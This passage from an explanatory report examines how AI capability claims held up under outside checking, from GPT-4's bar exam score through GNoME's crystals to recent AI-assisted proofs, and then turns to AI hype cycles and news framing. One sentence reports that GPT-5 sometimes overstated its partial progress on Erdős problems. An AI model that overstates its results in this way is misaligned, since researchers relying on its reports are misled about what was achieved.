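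Demirer and colleagues model this kind of bottleneck by combining the work that AI speeds up with the human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a very poor replacement for human effort. If X is the amount of code, H is the human effort and the two have equal weight, output is (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). When X and H are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, but even an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26. The equal weights are for illustration, but with any weights the gains level off unless the human stage also speeds up.

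Finished work is also useful only if someone wants it. Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and the software site SourceForge. In most of these, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't, and a larger share of new apps have almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data can't show which, but either way it would be wrong to treat a rise in code as an equal rise in the value of software to its users.

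### Where the gap has narrowed

These limits have eased. Autocomplete alone raised software releases by 10%, and all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%, so newer tools have had more effect on finished software as well as on code. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen by a larger proportion, although AI still fails more than five out of six of the index's projects.

AI has advanced furthest on tasks that people can describe precisely and check quickly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The 65% average excludes this task, so it slightly understates what the models could do for Epoch. METR's test has a similar bias because its makers mostly write tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year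 or two. Models can therefore score low on a new test of real work because its makers have already left out the work that AI does well.

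## Which reported AI breakthroughs held up when checked?

Tests of real work show what AI can do in general, but not whether a particular news story was right. To judge individual stories, we can look at seven famous announcements, made between March 2023 and November 2026, that other people later checked. Three held up, and three turned out to be smaller than announced. The seventh involved a real proof of a theorem but started a dispute over credit.

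### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, and the most common pass mark is 270. The ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers, headlined its story *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

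Converting a bar exam score into a percentile requires data on how other people scored, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, tried to trace the source of OpenAI's figure and dated the first draft of the paper 8 May 2023, eight weeks after GPT-4's launch. In the journal version, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Martínez found that none of the score distributions OpenAI cited covered the bar exam. The most likely source is a percentile chart from Illinois for February 2019, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

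February is a poor month for this comparison because most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July, and they score lower. Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeating the exam, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time takers. Their average multiple-choice score is 143.8 in official data, and because the essays are scaled to match, their average total is about 287.6. The spread of scores around that average can be estimated from New York's pass rate for first-time takers, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

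| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. Martínez estimated that 31% of first-timers score below 270 and 62% score below GPT-4. Out of every 100 first-timers, 69 pass, and 31 of those 69, or 45%, score below GPT-4. The paper's abstract gives 48%, which is the figure its table lists for a score of 300.

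Martínez also reran the multiple-choice part 50 times, and GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.7% in the original study. Accuracy was 70.9% with a bare prompt and 79.5% with a tailored one that included worked examples, so the model could do better than the published score. The essay score is less reliable. The original graders were lawyers without training in marking bar exams, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guides.

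VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the researchers who had run the simulated exam rejected the recalculation. But even Martínez's lower figures show a large improvement. The previous model, GPT-3.5, ranked at about the 2nd percentile of first-timers, so OpenAI's models went from a clear fail to a comfortable pass in one generation. The result is much weaker evidence of how well the model would do in legal practice, because the exam covers general principles rather than the law of any one state, and lawyers' work isn't answering multiple-choice questions.

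The recalculation reached the news in 2023, when VnExpress reported the new paper's estimate of the 68th percentile. More outlets covered it after the journal published the paper on 30 March 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's launch, including Live Science in *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*.

### DeepMind's 2.2 million crystals

On 29 November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI tool GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. Merchant and Cubuk (2023) called this "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge" in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*. TechRadar went further, writing in a headline that the crystals "could change the fate of humanity forever".

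GNoME proposes crystals by altering known ones or by starting from chemical formulas. A neural network predicts which candidates are stable, and a standard physics calculation called density functional theory (DFT) checks its predictions. A crystal counts as stable if it can't reach a lower energy by breaking up into other compounds. All 2.2 million of GNoME's new crystals passed this test against the compounds known before GNoME, but only about 380,000 still passed when the comparison included the other new crystals.

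Merchant and Cubuk didn't explain the 800-year figure, but they wrote that earlier computational work had found 28,000 crystals in a decade. At that rate, finding 2.2 million would take about 786 years. The 380,000 most stable crystals are the fairer comparison, and finding them would take about 136 years. Both figures compare predictions with earlier predictions, and nobody had made most of these compounds.

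After finishing the GNoME project, DeepMind's researchers searched the scientific literature and found that other teams had already made 736 of the predicted crystals in laboratories. The Independent misreported this as a test, writing that outside researchers "tested DeepMind's breakthrough" by creating the 736. The matches are good evidence that GNoME can predict crystals that exist, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody counted the predicted crystals that chemists had tried and failed to make.

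Just over four months after the announcement, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published a critique titled *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* They picked ten of the 384,870 stable entries at random and found that every one was based on a known crystal structure. Many looked new only because GNoME had put very similar atoms in separate, orderly positions. In one predicted compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen, for example, the terbium and samarium atoms each have their own sites. In a real crystal the two would almost certainly mix at random, giving the same structure as a known lanthanum compound. DFT misses this mixing because it describes crystals at absolute zero, where heat doesn't shuffle the atoms.

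Cheetham and Seshadri also counted more than 18,000 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up nearly 11% of the list. They objected to calling the compounds "materials", a word normally used for compounds that are useful for something. They still judged the underlying approach sound and expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds, although they had not yet found any.

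DeepMind replied, "We stand by all claims", and told 404 Media (*Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*) that it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. This is a reasonable defence of part of the claim, since Cheetham and Seshadri themselves include new compositions in known structures among the discoveries chemists want.

Later audits of GNoME support both sides. In *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026), only 3.3% of GNoME's structures matched entries from 55 sources on one test. This was the lowest share among nine collections; the highest was 29.2%. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examines 5,000 GNoME entries. Only 3.6% use a set of elements found in the experimental record since 1980, though 76.8% combine their elements in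 familiar proportions.

These comparisons don't show whether the predicted arrangement would survive in a real crystal. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) reports the energy needed to swap similar atoms in 23 GNoME entries that had failed a plausibility check. In 18, the energy was so low that the atoms would mix below room temperature, which was not true of any of the ten real crystals used for comparison. By December 2025, critics were calling for the journal *Nature* to retract the GNoME paper because of duplicates, according to *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures*, an article reposted on an investors' forum.

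The most direct check is to try to make the compounds. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that three databases list as stable or nearly so. Four formed ordered structures that nobody had reported before. Most of the rest came out disordered or separated into several substances. The targets didn't come from GNoME, but the databases judge stability much as GNoME does. Success also varies with the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a well-understood family, and another that made none of 15.

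DeepMind had also promoted a companion project in which a robotic laboratory at Berkeley made 41 supposedly new materials. Outside chemists concluded that none were new. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They rechecked 40 reported successes and confirmed 36, so the claim that the robots could make the compounds held up much better than the claim that the compounds were new.

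Sceptical coverage has since gone too far. In May 2026, Open Forum's *AI 'nothingburgers'* said that experts had dismissed GNoME's findings as hallucinations. Robert Palgrave of University College London did call some predictions "clearly nonsensical", but Cheetham and Seshadri found the overall compositions credible.

### Ten Erdős problems

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* compares the two posts. Weil's error was to describe problems that were only listed as open as previously unsolved.

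Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list on his Erdős Problems website, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Bloom hadn't known about them. Weil deleted the post, and Fortune (2025) covered the episode on 20 October. Checking took days at most, because Bloom was online and anyone could open the papers.

GPT-5 had still done something useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the experiment's own account, says researchers gave the model a link to each problem, or a screenshot of it, and told it to search for a solution despite the "open" label. They saw no invented references, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress. Mathematicians usually have to follow long chains of citations or guess which phrase another field uses for the same idea, but with GPT-5 they could paste in the problem.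 The headline "AI finds ten forgotten solutions" would have been accurate and still interesting.

Careful people can also mistake a solved problem for an open one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI, with human experts checking, worked through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. Of the 13 it addressed, five had solutions that seemed new and eight had solutions already in the literature. A wiki that tracks such attempts also lists 24 problems for which someone found comparable published work only after the AI had produced its answer. AI has since solved Erdős problems that really were open, including the two that GPT-6 Astra solved from Bloom's own selection.

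### Sofic groups and 722 manuscripts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced a result about sofic groups. A group is an abstract description of symmetry, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as desired. OpenAI's model did prove a theorem, but the proof drew on papers from 2016 and 2019, which led to a dispute over credit.

An AI-proved theorem is no less true or worth having if its decisive idea was already in print, since mathematicians build on earlier papers too. But someone who reads that AI has proved a theorem may picture it starting with only the question, and a proof checker can confirm each step without showing where the ideas came from. If the decisive idea was already published, the result is better evidence that a model can find, combine and finish existing ideas than that it can invent new ones.

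On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, the source of the 372 solved or partly solved problems discussed earlier. The next day it withdrew three of them (0.4%) over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

Three faulty papers is a minimum, because one day is a short time to read 722. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% came with computer-checkable proof code, which leaves roughly 400 for people to read. Even if 30 papers turned out to be faulty, about 96% would stand. A story about the withdrawals alone would have been accurate but would have given a poor idea of the release.

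According to the manuscripts, the model also needed little help. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that it received most of the problems with a single prompt.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The newsletter Understanding AI reported the result accurately under the headline *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

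The community around the proof language Lean certified the 17-million-line proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had to read every line, because Lean's checker goes through each step mechanically. People only need to confirm that the final statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. Several groups could run the check independently. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, then confirmed a 76,000-line version and the proof's extension to a wider family of functions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

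Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows what a strong mathematician and a strong model can do together. The October manuscripts are better evidence of what a model can do alone, though on easier problems.

The proof has had little practical effect so far. Mathematicians had proved many theorems on the condition that the hypothesis was true, and those theorems now hold unconditionally. But programmers could already write software that assumed the hypothesis, so the proof alone doesn't give them a faster way to factor numbers or break codes.

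### An attack on lattice cryptography

Ten days later Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model. Lattice systems hide a secret in a geometric puzzle, such as finding the nearest point in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Quantum computers could break much of today's encryption but are not known to solve such puzzles quickly, so governments are adopting lattice systems. One paper presents a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Lean has checked the proofs.

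The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain puzzles on grids with extra regularity in quasi-polynomial time. One form of quasi-polynomial growth is n^(log₂ n) steps for a puzzle of size n. At n = 1,024 that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ. This is an enormous improvement to a theorist, but 2¹⁰⁰ is still about 10³⁰ steps, so the attack may matter a great deal to cryptographers without putting anyone's messages at risk.

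The headlines about "encryption-breaking" were wrong about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards based on lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break them. On 3 December NIST, which sets those standards, said it remained confident in them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported the expert view in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

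"Not a threat" is a little too reassuring, because the panel expects the attack to improve. The panel still advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. The timing made the story easier to confuse with another, since US officials were urging a faster switch that same week because of unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency had to explain that those discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work.

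### What separated the cases

| Announcement | Result | Ability | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's bar exam (March 2023) | Pass confirmed, essay marks uncertain, "top 10%" wrong | Passes the exam, ranks near the middle of those who pass | Little evidence about legal practice |
| GNoME's crystals (November 2023) | Calculations real, novelty much smaller than claimed | Proposes plausible compounds, mostly in known structures | No use shown for the listed compounds when critics checked |
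| GPT-5's ten Erdős problems (October 2025) | Solutions real but already published | Searches the literature well | Saves mathematicians time |
| Sofic groups (summer 2026) | Theorem proved, credit disputed | Builds a proof on earlier papers | New mathematics |
| 722 manuscripts (October 2026) | Three withdrawn | Solves or advances about 9% of the problems tried | New mathematics, no direct practical use yet |
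| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Proved | Mathematician and model working together | Conditional theorems now hold outright |
| Lattice cryptography (November 2026) | Proved | Finds new attacks and security proofs | Standards stand, though the attack may improve |

Each company had something real to announce. In the three claims that turned out to be overstated, the false part was a comparison with what people had already done. The companies said that a model beat 90% of exam candidates, that a set of crystals amounted to 800 years of knowledge, and that a model had solved problems nobody else had. To get these comparisons right, they had to know who sat the exam, which crystals chemists had already made, and what was in obscure papers. DeepMind and OpenAI knew much less about these things than about their own models, which they could test as often as they liked.

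The cases also differ in how easily an outsider could check them. Strangers could use Lean to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis overnight, without trusting Anthropic or understanding the argument. Bloom needed only the list and the papers. Martínez had to reconstruct a population of exam candidates from scattered public data, which took weeks. GNoME was the slowest to check, because two experts spent a good deal of time on a tiny part of the list, and a full test would mean making the compounds. One of the quicker methods, which Di Gianluca and colleagues used for some of their samples, took a week at 1,000 °C. When a claim takes more work to check, an exaggeration circulates for longer, and a company may also be tempted to announce it before anyone has checked.

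Even when a result is easy to check, its practical effect may not be. Lean could confirm the lattice attack but not whether it put anyone's bank account at risk, and experts' answer to that question is still provisional.

Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations from others. The announcements that held up all came from the last three months of the period, when models were far stronger, and all were in mathematics or close to it, where proof is possible. The cases were also chosen because they were famous. Famous claims attract people who want to check them, and correcting a big claim is more newsworthy, while a modest exaggeration about an office product may never be checked. The share that held up here therefore doesn't show how often AI announcements in general hold up.

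## Do booms and disappointments in AI follow a cycle?

People were reading too much into AI demonstrations long before GPT-4 was tested on the bar exam. Histories of the field often describe alternating summers, when funding and enthusiasm grew, and winters, when both shrank because the technology had fallen short of what was promised. The earlier episodes each began with a narrow demonstration that people took for a general ability, but they ended in very different ways, so this pattern may not be a reliable guide to today's excitement.

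### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes the program, which had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries that included both word stems and endings. Given the word "ugla", the computer split it into the stem "ugl-" and the ending "-a". One rule translated the stem as "angle" if the ending was "-a" and as "coal" if it was "-ya". Another rule translated the ending as "of" and moved it to the front, which gave "of angle".

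The program's rules could look only at neighbouring items, and no dictionary entry had more than two translations. None of the sixty or so Russian sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. Most were about chemistry, and a bigger dictionary would have let the program translate more chemistry sentences with the same patterns. The reporters most liked the 20 or so sentences on other topics, such as military courts, for which the team had written special dictionary entries.

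The newspapers did mention the tiny vocabulary, and the exaggeration was mostly in the forecasts. Plumb wrote in *Russian Is Turned into English by a Fast Electronic Translator*, in *The New York Times*, that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words or languages the device could handle. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might translate important areas of several languages in "five, perhaps three, years". One newspaper reported an estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary but only about 17 times as many rules, so most new words would have had to fit existing rules. When the Georgetown group returned to the problem in 1956, it gave up the 1954 method within months.

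Eight years of work at Georgetown didn't produce translations that people could use without correction. US government agencies had set up a committee, ALPAC, to review the field. ALPAC (1966) cites tests in which people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics texts were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. In 1962, correcting Georgetown's machine output took slightly longer than translating by hand and cost more. The committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation and called the early demonstrations "deceptively encouraging". In *Science*, Nelson (1967) presented the findings as a victory for "plain untransistorized man".

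In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) blames the ALPAC report for ending substantial US funding of machine translation for about twenty years, although some projects continued and Georgetown's funding had already stopped in 1963. He agrees that the translations were poor, but he thinks the committee was wrong to compare general systems working on unprepared text with a demonstration built for a fixed set of sentences. The committee also considered only the US government's need for Russian translations, and it found more translators than work for them. The funding therefore fell partly because the government had little need for the technology.

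Researchers revived machine translation in the 1980s, and it eventually became an everyday tool, using different methods. Dostert correctly predicted that machines would translate, but it took decades longer than he expected.

### A machine that would know it existed

In July 1958 *The New York Times* reported on the perceptron, a machine by the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that learned to sort images. It had 400 light sensors and filled a room. According to The Conversation, the story cited the US Navy as saying the perceptron would lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

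Rosenblatt (1958) also made large claims in his own article, announcing a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". But Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* describes film from the 1960s in which a researcher trains a perceptron to tell men from women by pressing a switch marked "wrong" or "right" after each answer. The perceptron misclassified the long-haired Beatle George Harrison as a woman.

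In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies the signal from each sensor by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights after each wrong output. A perceptron like this can't solve even some very small problems. Suppose there are two sensors, which send 1 when lit and 0 when dark, and the output should be "yes" only if exactly one is lit. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. Then a and b must each be greater than t, so a + b must be greater than 2t. The output must be "no" when both sensors are dark, so t can't be negative, and 2t is at least t. That makes a + b greater than t, so the output is wrongly "yes" when both are lit. Training can't fix this, but a network with an extra layer can solve the problem.

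In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of the limits of simple neural networks, which are usually said to have ended research on neural networks for years. Olazaran, a sociologist of science, argues that the evidence was open to more than one reading. He thinks the story that researchers had to abandon neural networks reflects the growing authority of symbolic AI, a rival approach that uses hand-written logical rules.

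The idea behind the perceptron survived. In the late 1980s a team at Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten postcodes, and faster chips and the internet's huge supply of examples later made much larger networks possible. Systems descended from the perceptron can now recognise images, hold conversations and produce text. The perceptron was an early version of the right technology, unlike the 1954 translation program, which was a dead end.

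### The winter that may not have happened

In the conventional account, overpromising led to a first AI winter. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says that US funders cut back after the ALPAC report, and British funders after a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Researchers had certainly overpromised. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years".

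In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh disputes the second half of this account. The British research council commissioned Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. In 1973, the US Congress barred the defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA) from funding work without a direct military purpose because it worried about the military's power over university research. Neither decision is good evidence of general disappointment with AI.

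Membership of the main US computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became more common in books. These figures measure interest rather than money or results, and Haigh accepts that the famous laboratories may have suffered. But people from those laboratories were the most likely to write memoirs and give speeches, so their bad years may have been mistaken for the whole field's.

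Haigh has no such doubts about the next bust, which he describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. In the early 1980s, companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. To build one, engineers interviewed the specialist, wrote rules, ran test cases and traced each mistake back to the rules that caused it. The best-known example, XCON, turned customers' orders for DEC computers into working configurations. It began with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

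XCON was a success, but buyers took it as proof that rules could replace experts in general. By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Most other companies struggled to build those skills, and the industry collapsed.

In 1984, before the bust, the AI researcher Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, within five years, military self-driving vehicles "fail to roll", every start-up fails and researchers rename their projects to avoid the word AI. He called this unlikely, but DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak.

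### Watson, driverless cars and radiologists

In 2011 IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM tried to build a healthcare business on that success. Haigh writes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM) that the business lost billions. Quiz questions have short answers that are already written down, but a doctor choosing a cancer treatment may have an incomplete record and no agreed answer. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022, though it still uses the Watson name for its watsonx software.

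The forecasts about self-driving cars were wrong mainly about timing. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, which didn't happen. In 2024 Haigh still described truly autonomous cars as elusive, but Waymo, Google's sister company, was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. In 2026 driverless taxis are an ordinary service in several US cities, while most cars elsewhere still need a driver. DARPA's cancelled project contributed to this by funding research at Carnegie Mellon that became a foundation for later self-driving work.

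In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists, many of whom use AI to flag suspicious scans. Hinton may have been roughly right about how well AI would recognise some diseases in images. But he was wrong to infer the effect on jobs from that ability alone, because radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

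### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known model of such episodes is the hype cycle, which the consulting firm Gartner has offered since 1995. It is a curve of expectations over time that rises steeply, falls sharply, then climbs more gently and levels off. The table describes its five stages and shows an attempt to fit two AI technologies to them.

| Stage | What happens in the model | Expert systems | Neural networks |
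|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | A demonstration attracts interest before there are useful products | Medical and chemical programs, 1960s–70s | Perceptron, 1958 |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Publicity and early successes lead people to expect too much | Mid-1980s | 1958, then the 2010s and 2023 |
| Trough of disillusionment | Products disappoint and suppliers fail | From the late 1980s | 1970s |
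| Slope of enlightenment | Users learn what the technology is good for | Little sign of one | Reading postcodes, late 1980s |
| Plateau of productivity | Adoption spreads and the benefits become clear | The industry never got there | Wide use by technology companies from the 2010s, during a new boom |

Neither expert systems nor neural networks fit the model well. Expert systems stop at the third stage, while neural networks have several peaks, and the later ones overlap the plateau. Vicsek and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the model as a folk theory, an explanation that people pass around because it sounds right. Studies of other technologies have found repeated cycles, smaller local hypes, and optimistic and pessimistic stories circulating at the same time. News coverage of AI has also had more than one peak.

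Expectations can also stay high for decades without a trough. The speech researcher Roberto Pieraccini recalls that people in the 1990s thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away, and kept saying so every year. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) cites a list of Bill Gates's predictions of when speech recognition would become mainstream, including 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Pieraccini admits he made such promises too.

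A bigger weakness is that the curve can't predict which technologies will recover. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas of disputed practicality, led to impressive prototypes and then to start-ups with university connections, and won their inventors major prizes. Relational databases became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. In the early 1980s, the curve would have predicted the same future for both technologies. The model also has no fixed timescale, so its defenders can call any fall in interest a trough and wait indefinitely for the recovery.

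A graph of enthusiasm for "artificial intelligence" joins the fall of one technology to the rise of another. During the long winter after 1987, neural network researchers mostly called their work machine learning or pattern recognition, and the name AI came back only after the new methods had begun to work. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, is subtitled "After people stopped caring, artificial intelligence got more interesting." Galanos (2023) also urges historians to move beyond summers and winters, and to study AI's development together with the internet's.

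### Promises that change what gets built

Sociologists of expectations study how promises affect the present, whether or not they later come true. They call expectations performative, meaning they change events by leading people to act. Vicsek and colleagues explain that a shared vision of the future can attract investors, justify policies and set research agendas.

Publicity can lead to funding indirectly, as it did after the 1954 translation demonstration. Dostert wanted the demonstration to attract money, but the US government offered Georgetown nothing at first. Soviet researchers read about it, and by early 1956 they had a prototype with a similar design. Georgetown got a grant that June, apparently because of the Soviet interest, and the money came from the CIA.

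Something similar happened in the 1980s. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading developer of expert systems who co-founded three companies, warned that Japan would overtake the US in computing unless the government invested heavily. Japan's programme was ambitious, but its results were disappointing. Japan's rivals launched their own programmes, and the new money helped create a job market in which a few months of AI experience could get someone a well-paid job.

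Discouraging stories also help bring about what they describe. Hutchins writes that an interest in machine translation became almost shameful after the ALPAC report. A widely used 1983 AI textbook dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences because no such attempt had "met with any degree of success". Students who learned AI from that book had little reason to work on the approach that now dominates the field.

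More funding doesn't always produce the promised progress. In 1964 Victor Yngve, who led translation research at MIT, concluded that machines would need to understand what they were translating, and nobody knew how to make them do that. More grants for writing rules wouldn't have solved the problem. Today's language models, by contrast, improve when companies train them with more data and computing power, which money can buy. According to Haigh, GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train, and people expected the next generation to cost over $1 billion per model. Bold claims that attract investors may therefore help pay for the progress they predict, which was much less true in 1954.

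### The boom since 2022

After ChatGPT's launch, media attention to AI soared and then fell back, and in 2025 many stories suggested that progress was slowing. Someone who trusted Gartner's curve would have expected a long trough. Instead, METR's time horizons grew faster than before, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Past disappointments had also influenced some sceptics. In his 2024 column *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh gave ChatGPT six altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a game-show contestant improves the odds by switching doors. He had changed a word or two in each so that switching no longer helped. ChatGPT recommended switching every time. Haigh concluded that it was faking its reasoning, and that a technology so good at faking intelligence was unlikely to be the best basis for real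 intelligence. The test was fair evidence about that version of ChatGPT, but little evidence about models two years later.

The hype cycle model doesn't specify when each stage happens, so the events of 2025 and 2026 neither confirm nor refute it. A defender could say that 2025 was a brief trough and 2026 is the recovery, or that the real trough is still to come.

Haigh gives three reasons why AI was vulnerable in earlier decades: a few laboratories did most of the work, they needed very expensive computers, and they produced little that anyone would buy. The first two still apply to the leading companies. The third, which he thinks was perhaps the most important, no longer does, since businesses and individuals now pay for AI products on a large scale. The field would no longer run out of money if a few government agencies lost interest, though it could still slow down if investors did.

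Real achievements can also be overhyped. Pieraccini regards language models as one of the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing, but thinks people describe them as more finished and autonomous than they are. For example, software vendors often promote teams of cooperating AI agents, but in his experiments with a travel-planning task, a single agent did as well as several when both used the same amount of computing power.

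Investors can lose money even when a technology succeeds. Haigh gives the example of American railways, which transformed the country in the nineteenth century after overexcited investors had paid for far too many lines. The network equipment maker Cisco briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. When Haigh wrote, it was no longer in the top 50, although its sales and profits had grown. He expects investors in generative AI to be disappointed even if the technology lives up to the hype. If share prices crash, reporters may well announce another AI winter, but the crash alone wouldn't show that the models had stopped improving.

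## How does news coverage shape what people expect of AI?

News coverage influences what people expect of AI, but the changes researchers have measured in experiments are modest. Most studies rely on surveys, which can't separate the effect of the news from everything else people know and believe.

### Agenda setting and framing

Agenda setting is influence over which topics people think about. If newspapers put AI on their front pages for a month and more people then name it as one of the country's most important issues, the papers have set the agenda, even if readers disagreed with every article. Framing influences how people think about a topic once it has their attention. When a hospital buys software that looks for tumours in scans, for example, one reporter may write about shorter waiting times and another about the doctors who no longer look at each scan.

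*Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* reports that more than 500 published studies of agenda setting show that topics in the news become more important to the public, though to varying degrees. It also cites a review of studies that followed people over time, which found that the effects of a frame outlast the first exposure and may influence later decisions. This evidence is about news in general. The effects could be stronger for AI because, as the Chilean study argues, most people have hardly any other source of knowledge about a new technology. That is less true now that anyone can use a chatbot, and people who have seen one invent a reference will probably be somewhat suspicious of stories about superhuman research assistants.

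Readers also rarely meet only one frame. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used software to sort millions of newspaper articles and social media posts by topic, and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found three main debates: whether engineers design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from huge amounts of computing power, whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a colleague, and whether to speed up or slow down AI development. Journalists, companies and users all promote their favourite frames in what sociologists call a framing contest. The interviews covered people who work with AI, so they are weaker evidence of how ordinary readers choose between the frames.

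Readers' existing beliefs also shape what they expect of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. People tend to support AI where it seems to extend human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust it where it seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties, as in surveillance. They may also trust a medical AI system partly because they trust the health service that uses it. Two patients could therefore form different expectations from the same article about the tumour software.

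### Experiments with headlines

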